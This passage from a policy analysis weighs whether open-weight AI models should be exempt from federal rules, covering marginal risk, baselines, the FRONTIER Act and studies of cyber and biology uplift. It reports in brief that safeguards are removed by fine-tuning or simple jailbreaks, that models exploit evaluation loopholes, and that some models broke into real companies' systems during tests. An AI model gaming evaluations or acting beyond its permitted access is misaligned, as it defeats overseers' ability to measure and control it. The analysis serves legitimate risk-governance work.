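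Another reply is that models overlap. If ten models all help with the same step of an attack, the second adds almost nothing to the first. This is true, but a correct measurement of the second model's marginal risk would already be near zero. The total reaches 63 percent only if each model adds 5 percent beyond what earlier models made possible, and whether real releases do this is an empirical question.

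A harsher critic rejects the whole concept. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* compares AI developers to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would hardly make that acceptable. A commenter objected that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should still be between a third and a tenth of the total. The post's author answered with a case of three developers who are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

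1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2 percent

Without the third developer it is:

1 − 0.2^2 = 96 percent

The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though its own conduct is extremely dangerous.

A defender of the marginal-risk argument can accept this arithmetic. If the government can stop only the third developer, doing so reduces the risk by just 3.2 points. But a rule that bound all three would remove the whole 99.2 percent. An exemption also covers a whole class of releases, so its marginal risk should be measured by comparing a world with every release it would allow to a world in which the rule applied to all of them. In the earlier example, if the rule would have stopped all ten releases, the exemption's marginal risk is 63 percent, not 5. This seems to be the most serious gap between the marginal-risk argument and the conclusion that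 open weights should be exempt. The gap is smaller where a federal rule has no reach, because releases by foreign developers would happen in both worlds.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline is the state of the world without the release, and analysts can describe that world in several ways. Suppose researchers ask groups of novices to break into a test network. With a new open-weight model whose safeguards the researchers have removed, 26 percent succeed. The other figures in this invented example depend on what a group uses instead:

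| Baseline | Success rate | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 10% | 16 points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 13% | 13 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 24% | 2 points |

The developer could truthfully report any of these differences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that developers specify it.

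Naming the baseline would help, but the right baseline depends on the decision a regulator is making. If officials can only block one release, the baseline should include the existing open-weight model, because attackers will have it either way. Measured against that baseline, the new release adds 2 points. If the developer is choosing between publishing the weights and selling access through an API, the right baseline is the same model behind that API. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version would be safe, since users get past API safeguards too. An official who wants to know whether total risk has become intolerable needs a fixed baseline from before the series of releases.

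The answer also depends on the attacker, since a state hacking unit may gain almost nothing from a model that greatly helps a novice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run their tests, as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a drug trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing it in advance would make it harder for a developer to see the results and then choose the attacker who gained least.

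Tse and colleagues suggest a practical rule for deciding how much testing an open-weight release needs, based on how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. One that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them a lighter check. The rule concentrates testing where surprises are most likely, but a model's category can change while its abilities stay the same. An open-weight model that matches the best closed models in January could be well below the best ones available in December. A lighter check would then make sense only if defenders had used the year to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

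The framework partly compensates by recommending lower danger thresholds for open weights than for closed models. It also recommends that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning it. This testing matters whichever baseline is used. If the developer in the invented example had tested its model with safeguards intact, the model might have scored 12 percent and appeared to add no risk beyond that of a closed model.

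### Companies that use one another as a baseline

AI companies already use marginal risk in their safety frameworks, which describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that these frameworks are especially valuable when a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than just replacing existing tools that work equally well.

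Comparing a model with a competitor's is more controversial. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks did this explicitly or implicitly in October 2025:

| Company | What it compares its model with | Effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival's model that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and arguing for regulation |
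| OpenAI | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | It could adjust its safeguards under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | It may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | The model is "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur in that world |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | The comparison contributes to the model's risk rating |
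| Amazon | Public research and tools such as internet search | The model passes a threshold only if it adds material help |

Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic has replaced the version in the table, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the revision, says the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The OpenAI clause comes from the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still described as its foundation when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

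These comparisons could progressively weaken safeguards across the industry. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite it as a reason to weaken its own, and a third can then cite both, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does use a comparative standard, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The AI clauses can let a company compare itself with a much less careful competitor.

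Another problem with Meta's test is that if two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model may count as "critical". An attack might be possible with either one, so neither is essential, and both companies can say that the attack would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who got cancer after working at several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

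Weaker safeguards can increase total risk even when a rival's model really is more dangerous. Total risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. Accidental harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, also grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

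OpenAI's conditions partly address this. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That should prevent its safeguards from becoming as weak as those of the least careful company, though it could still weaken them as that company weakens its own. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can confirm these facts about a competitor, because developers often keep their safeguards and test results secret.

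That doubt is weaker when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can download the weights, measure what the model can do and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. If a capable open-weight model is already available, stricter refusals from a closed model will not stop an attacker who can run the open one. A company that cites an open release therefore has a better case than one that cites a closed rival. But this also means an open release can weaken the safeguards on closed models, and an analysis of the open model alone would miss that effect.

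There is some reason to expect companies to use the opportunity. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises the honesty of Anthropic's 2026 revision but raises the concern that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

### The burden of proof

The evidence on marginal risk is often too limited to show whether a particular model adds much. In those cases, whether a release is acceptable depends on who has the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues say the incomplete studies do not show an increased risk from open models, but the studies don't show that the risk is low either.

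A small experiment may not show whether a model adds risk. Suppose 20 people attempt a dangerous task with web search and 2 succeed, while another 20 use a new model and 4 succeed. The model seems to have doubled the success rate. But if the same 6 people would have succeeded with either tool, random assignment would put at least 4 of them in the model's group about one time in three. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model increased the success rate, but it doesn't rule out an increase either.

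David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, adds that in the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer required to prove safety before publishing weights might never manage it for a highly capable model.

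Defenders of open release argue that this shows the requirement is unreasonable, since nobody could have proved the web safe either. Opponents answer that proof of danger may arrive only after publication, when nobody can withdraw the weights. Both points have merit, and they suggest that the burden of proof should depend on the stakes. A model far below the existing frontier deserves a presumption in favour of release, but that presumption is much harder to defend for a model that would be the first to give the public some dangerous ability.

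An exemption settles this question in advance, so the developer of an exempt model doesn't have to show anything about its risk. The government has to find enough evidence to end the exemption. As long as the evidence is thin, the exemption will probably stay in place, whatever the real risk is.

### Low marginal risk and reporting

These disagreements are mostly about restriction. Low marginal risk is a weaker reason to exempt open-weight models from reporting than from restriction, because officials may need the reports to find out whether the risk is low. Calculating marginal risk requires test results for both the new model and the baseline, and before release the developer may be the only one with results for the new model.

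Outsiders can test published weights only after the release, so their ability to do so is a weak argument against reporting. Open developers can better argue that reports on weak models would waste everyone's time, because a model plainly inferior to existing ones adds little risk to measure. That is a reason to set a sensible reporting threshold for all models, open or closed.

Reports can also address the accumulation problem. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's new periodic risk reports should describe a model's absolute risk even when competitors' models are just as dangerous and its marginal risk is therefore small. Officials could see from a series of such reports that total risk had risen by 63 percent even though each release added only 5 percent.

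### The baseline in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act shows how much can depend on a few words about the baseline. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

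- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance "that is not publicly available";
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A separate clause excludes risk posed by information the public can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

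Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model that helps people build cyber weapons, and a year later another company publishes a model that gives the same help. Under the exclusion, the earlier model doesn't count toward the baseline because it is a foundation model, although a textbook or a website would. The baseline is therefore close to a pre-AI one, which prevents a series of releases from gradually lowering the standard.

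The phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit. Anyone can download the earlier model, so the second company could argue that the assistance its model gives is already publicly available and falls outside the weapons part of the definition. On this reading, the bill has a post-AI baseline for weapons, so one dangerous open release would make the next one easier to defend.

| What the public already has | Does it count under the exclusion? | Does it count under "publicly available"? |
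|---|---|---|
| A textbook or website with the same information | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier open-weight model that gives the same help | No | Arguably |
| A closed model that anyone can pay to use | No | Arguably, unless its safeguards block the help |
| A website that has copied the earlier model's answers | Yes, if read literally | Yes |

A court would have arguments for either reading. Judges usually try to give every phrase some effect, and the words "other than a foundation model" would have very little effect in weapons cases if help from an earlier model counted as publicly available. But judges also tend to assume that different words have different meanings, and the drafters left the limit out of the weapons clause. The argument for excluding earlier models seems somewhat stronger, since the drafters evidently considered models as a source and decided not to count them. Congress could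 remove the doubt by repeating the limit in the weapons clause.

The table's last row shows a different kind of gap. If someone posts an open-weight model's answers on a website, the website is literally a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion would apply to the next model that gives those answers. But the exclusion covers only information, not the help a model gives when it spends hours correcting a user's faulty attack code, which no web page offers.

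Neither phrase would help the developer of a model that attacks computers on its own or escapes control very much. Those parts of the definition have no condition about public availability, and the exclusion concerns information in a model's output. The developer could use only the asbestos mines' defence, arguing that its model did not "materially contribute" to the harm because an earlier one would have caused it anyway.

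The choice of reading would affect the bill's restrictions more than its reports. Training compute determines whether the developer of a new model must publish a report, so a low marginal risk would not exempt the developer, although the report might contain fewer assessments of catastrophic risk. But an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk. If weapons help from earlier open-weight models counted as publicly available, the Secretary of Commerce might be unable to suspend a new model for giving the same help.

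## How much risk have open releases been found to add?

OpenAI made what is probably the most direct measurement of marginal risk in August 2025, before it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Its researchers adapted the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could, then compared it with models people could already use. Most other studies measure how capable open models are, or how much AI of any kind helps people, rather than the marginal risk of an open release.

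### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an attacker who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which the researchers say misses the main danger. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, and gave further versions extra training in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

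For biology, the researchers compared the adapted model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. For cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss against o3 | Adapted gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of laboratory work | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
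| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1 |
| Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols supplied by experts | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above R1 |
| Hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

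In biology, the adapted model was usually the best open one, mostly by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group also judged the adapted versions to be below the level OpenAI calls "High" in both fields. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

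The biology results are differences in test scores, so they measure marginal capability rather than marginal risk. Nobody knows how many more attacks would succeed if a model scored 3 to 5 points higher. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack.

The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not adapt the other open models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets past all of its safeguards. Real customers had a more restricted o3, so gpt-oss may have added more to what they could do than the scores show. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

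The cybersecurity results are less informative about marginal risk because the comparison included no open model. The simulated networks were too hard to reveal any difference between the models. On hacking challenges of professional difficulty, extra training barely helped, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

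Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, and had little to do with hacking. Making models better at long tasks of any kind will remove the same weaknesses, and models have improved a great deal at such tasks since 2025. The study supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025, but it is poor evidence about the risk of releasing an open model now.

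OpenAI also had an interest in a low estimate, since it wanted to publish the model, but it brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, for the outside tests in the table. Those results were slightly less favourable to release than OpenAI's own, because the adapted model matched o3 on average instead of falling below it.

### Trials with novices in biology

A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a model can help someone with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gave such help to 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet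 without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success.

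In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. These errors may be one reason AI didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

The trial was also too small to settle the question, given how few people finished. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent. The trial had groups of 76 and 77, so the lack of a significant difference is some evidence against very large effects but doesn't rule out a doubling.

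*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, found a much larger effect. Novices with AI answered over 17 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices who had only the internet. (The headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be a ratio of odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times.) The exception was a long virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that test, so they suspect that AI mostly helps people find the right literature and gives less advantage to people who already have it.

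The two results are compatible because the AI models of mid-2025 were much better at answering questions about an experiment than at making up for a lack of laboratory experience. A government worried about novices would give more weight to the laboratory trial, since a person has to do the physical work to produce a weapon. Neither study provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might benefit more from better answers.

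Both studies measure what AI adds to the internet, so they don't measure what an open release adds when closed models are already available. To measure that, researchers would need to compare a group using a closed model with its safeguards on and a group using an open model with its safeguards removed. The laboratory trial did come close to the conditions of an open release in one respect, because the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

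The laboratory trial therefore suggests a rough upper limit on how much open models of mid-2025 could help novices. If the best closed models of that period gave only modest help with those filters off, an open model that was no more capable would probably not have given more. The limit applies only to models of that period. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies testing new models in 2025 were already unable to rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies added safeguards before releasing those models.

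### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers also estimate how many months open models trail closed ones. Defenders of an exemption often rely on this gap, since an open model that can do what closed models could already do months earlier seems unlikely to add much risk.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models on an index that combines many general tests. For each open release, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4, 2026. No better open model had come out by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days (64 + 29). By then the best closed model scored 368.

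The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated it using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of roughly six to seven months earlier. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

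Other groups have used different methods to measure how far open models lag behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models by release date on 70 narrow hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general estimate from May 2026, which averaged the gap since January.

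| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | The best available | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |

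Raschka's figure differs from Lee and Barry's partly because they measured from different dates. Lee and Barry counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September at the latest, so its gap at release was about a month shorter, or around five months, compared with two for Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also measured different models, and GLM-5.3 was the leading open model at hacking before Kimi's weights were public. The rest of the difference is probably because open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's estimates also show a larger gap in hacking, though it made them five months apart.

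There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag also varies a lot between releases. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

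He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would put open models further behind the best models in existence. But private models matter little for marginal risk because attackers can't use them, and counting them in the gap would make open releases look less significant than they are.

The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which came out 175 days behind the closed frontier, almost three times Kimi's gap at release. An exemption limited to American open models would therefore cover models that are further behind, so it would add less risk. Kimi and GLM-5.3 would have come out with or without the exemption.

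### What a gap of some months implies

Every estimate in the table measures capability. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing what attackers could already do with the older closed model, which depends on its safeguards. If attackers could make GPT-5.5 do whatever they wanted in April, GLM-5.3 gave them little in September except a lower price. But GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of its ability that many attackers could use freely if GPT-5.5's safeguards usually worked.

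The available evidence favours the second account. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors but also helped defenders.

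These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if governments and customers distrust open ones. But SaferAI, a non-profit, reached a similar result with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither group measured how many attackers had gained a new ability, so Anthropic's conclusion about marginal risk is a judgement based on tests of capability and safeguards.

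The delay before open models catch up also gives defenders time to fix flaws. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April and let selected organisations use it first. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before an open model had comparable skill. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September could not exploit a flaw that had been fixed in May. This is the best argument that a delay of several months lowers marginal risk, although the delay protects only organisations that install the fixes.

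A six-month head start also works less well for new flaws. When a software company publishes a correction, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users who haven't yet received the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The test measured what GLM-5.3 can do, not how much it adds to other tools. But a six-month head start can't remove this weakness, because every new set of corrections gives attackers another opportunity.

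If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, an open model will match the closed models of October 2026 in about April or May 2027. An official who exempts open weights because they lag is accepting that those abilities will be available without a developer's safeguards by then, unless the exemption ends first. A longer gap makes this easier to accept, because defenders have more time to prepare and attackers will have had longer to find a way around the closed model's safeguards anyway. If an open model took the lead, the lag would no longer be a reason to exempt open weights.

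### Attacks that use open models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), concerned software that lets AI models carry out an attack with little human direction. Security professionals originally built such tools to test their clients' defences. The agency said the cost of attacks is falling because attackers combine these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

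The resellers give criminals access to models through other people's accounts, so some attackers have a substitute for open weights. The agency did not say how many attacks involved open weights and how many involved resellers. The rise also can't be attributed to any one release based on timing, because the attack tools spread and closed models improved during the same months.

The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain, and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. But it also said the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Lower costs can increase harm even if attackers gain no new abilities, so these findings don't establish that the marginal risk is low. A criminal who spends $10,000 on break-in attempts that each cost $100 and succeed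 1 percent of the time can expect one victim. If the cost per attempt falls to $10 and nothing else changes, the expected number rises to ten.

Three weeks earlier, the agency had been more cautious about the effect in practice. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers are mainly using AI against old weaknesses, but they suggest that the evidence of harm was still at an early stage in November.

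The evidence is much stronger for sexual images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Criminals choose these models over the alternatives, which suggests that open releases added to the risk. However, systematic data on how often people misuse AI-generated content is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. An exemption from the federal rules for powerful models would make little difference to this harm, because image generators small enough to run on a phone almost certainly took far less computation to train than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

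### Break-ins by closed models

Some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved closed models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

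These were accidents in the developers' own tests, whereas the NCSC was describing deliberate attacks by criminals and others. They belong in the baseline because they show that a model can do damage even when its weights are private. But they don't show that open models are safer, since someone running an equally capable open model with the same configuration error could have had the same accident. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their risk framework for open weights because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

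Open weights can also help victims of cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in by an OpenAI model. A full estimate of marginal risk would subtract this kind of benefit, which counts of attacks don't include.

### What incident counts leave out

A lower incident count for open or closed models doesn't show that they are safer. Anthropic could examine its four cases because it had records of what its models did. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records, and Casper and colleagues note that even researchers struggle to track where open models spread and what people do with them.

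Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. Developers detect 60 of the closed-model attacks, while investigators link 5 of the open-model attacks to a particular model. A count of known incidents would show twelve times as much misuse of closed models, although the true amounts are equal.

The people investigators miss may be the most dangerous. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting them takes expensive hardware and expertise. A state hacking unit has both, and is better than most criminals at hiding what it used.

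Even a complete count of attacks that used open models would not show how much risk open releases add, because some attackers would otherwise have used a reseller's account or an older model. Researchers could try to estimate the number of such attackers by comparing similar groups before and after a capable model became available. Without that comparison, a low or rising number of known attacks is only weak evidence about whether open releases are adding risk.

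## Does irreversible release call for stricter rules, or make rules pointless?

Both sides of the debate accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove many of a model's safeguards. Some people conclude that the government should test open-weight models more strictly than closed ones, because it can't reverse a release. Others conclude that testing them is pointless, because criminals will run a modified version that the testers never saw.

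### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It gave up the ability to do this for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues say are downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

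Besides correcting or withdrawing a closed model, its developer can monitor requests, suspend accounts and require proof of identity before allowing risky uses. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights.

An open developer can still slow a model's spread by removing the download, or release a safer replacement so that the dangerous version becomes obsolete sooner, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Many open developers also sell access through their own servers and can monitor those customers, but a customer they ban can download the weights instead.

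The safeguards inside an open model are also fragile, because training a model to refuse requests leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says safety training often acts like a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can bring those abilities back. Researchers have designed methods to resist this, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of training when other teams attacked them. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, so an attacker may not have to do the training.

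### Would a test examine the wrong model?

Some argue that testing is pointless because officials test the model the developer plans to publish, but anyone who intends serious harm removes the safeguards first. A good result therefore doesn't show that the version they use is safe.

This is a good argument against relying on refusal rates. But officials can also measure what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A criminal's version gets most of its knowledge and skill from the published weights, so this test examines something close to the model the criminal will run.

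Government testers already switch off safeguards when they evaluate closed models. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so for the American models in their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 attempted the offensive tasks even with its safeguards on.

K3 was clearly behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker wants. The leading models achieved this on 20 tasks on average.

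Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of the model on July 23. Although the assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests, it shows that governments can learn something useful about an open model before its release becomes irreversible. The two agencies had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights, but if K3 had turned out to be far ahead of every other model, they could at least have warned people who defend computer networks.

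Testers can still underestimate a model, since they can't try every modification beforehand. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported pre-release tests of a version deliberately trained to be harmful. They worry that weak testing standards encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that perform well on the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected.

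If testers miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can respond when it is later found, but the release of an open model can't be undone. It therefore makes more sense to require a wider margin of safety for open models than to skip testing them. UK AISI calls testing adversarially fine-tuned versions "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. It also rates audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models.

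### How much the last chance is worth

An invented example shows why a test before release can be worth more for an open model. Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model causes $100 million of damage for every month that criminals can use it. If the model is closed, the developer notices the problem after a month and withdraws it:

expected damage = 0.05 × $100 million × 1 = $5 million

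If the model is open, criminals use it until it is obsolete, perhaps 20 months later:

expected damage = 0.05 × $100 million × 20 = $100 million

A test that stopped half of all dangerous models before release would prevent $2.5 million of expected damage from the closed model and $50 million from the open one. The test would be 20 times as valuable for the open model, even though both are equally likely to be dangerous.

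The test is worth less if other open models are on the way. If a foreign company will publish an equally dangerous model four months later, stopping the first one prevents only four months of damage, and the test is worth $10 million. If such a model is already public, the test is worth almost nothing for preventing misuse. Irreversibility matters in proportion to the risk a release adds, so it is a poor reason to test models that are much less capable than ones people can already download.

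An official who wrongly delays a release can allow it next month, but one who wrongly allows it can't take it back. This is a good reason to wait while testers are still learning about the model. Once they have learned what they can, more delay keeps the model from users and researchers without improving the decision.

Irreversibility also affects reporting rules, mainly through their deadlines. If a report is due on the day of deployment, as under the FRONTIER Act, the government can still read it and suspend a closed model if necessary. With an open model, people may have copies before any official has finished reading. An earlier deadline for open developers would fix this without requiring them to get permission. They still couldn't carry out duties that depend on control after release, such as monitoring users.

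### The case for equal treatment

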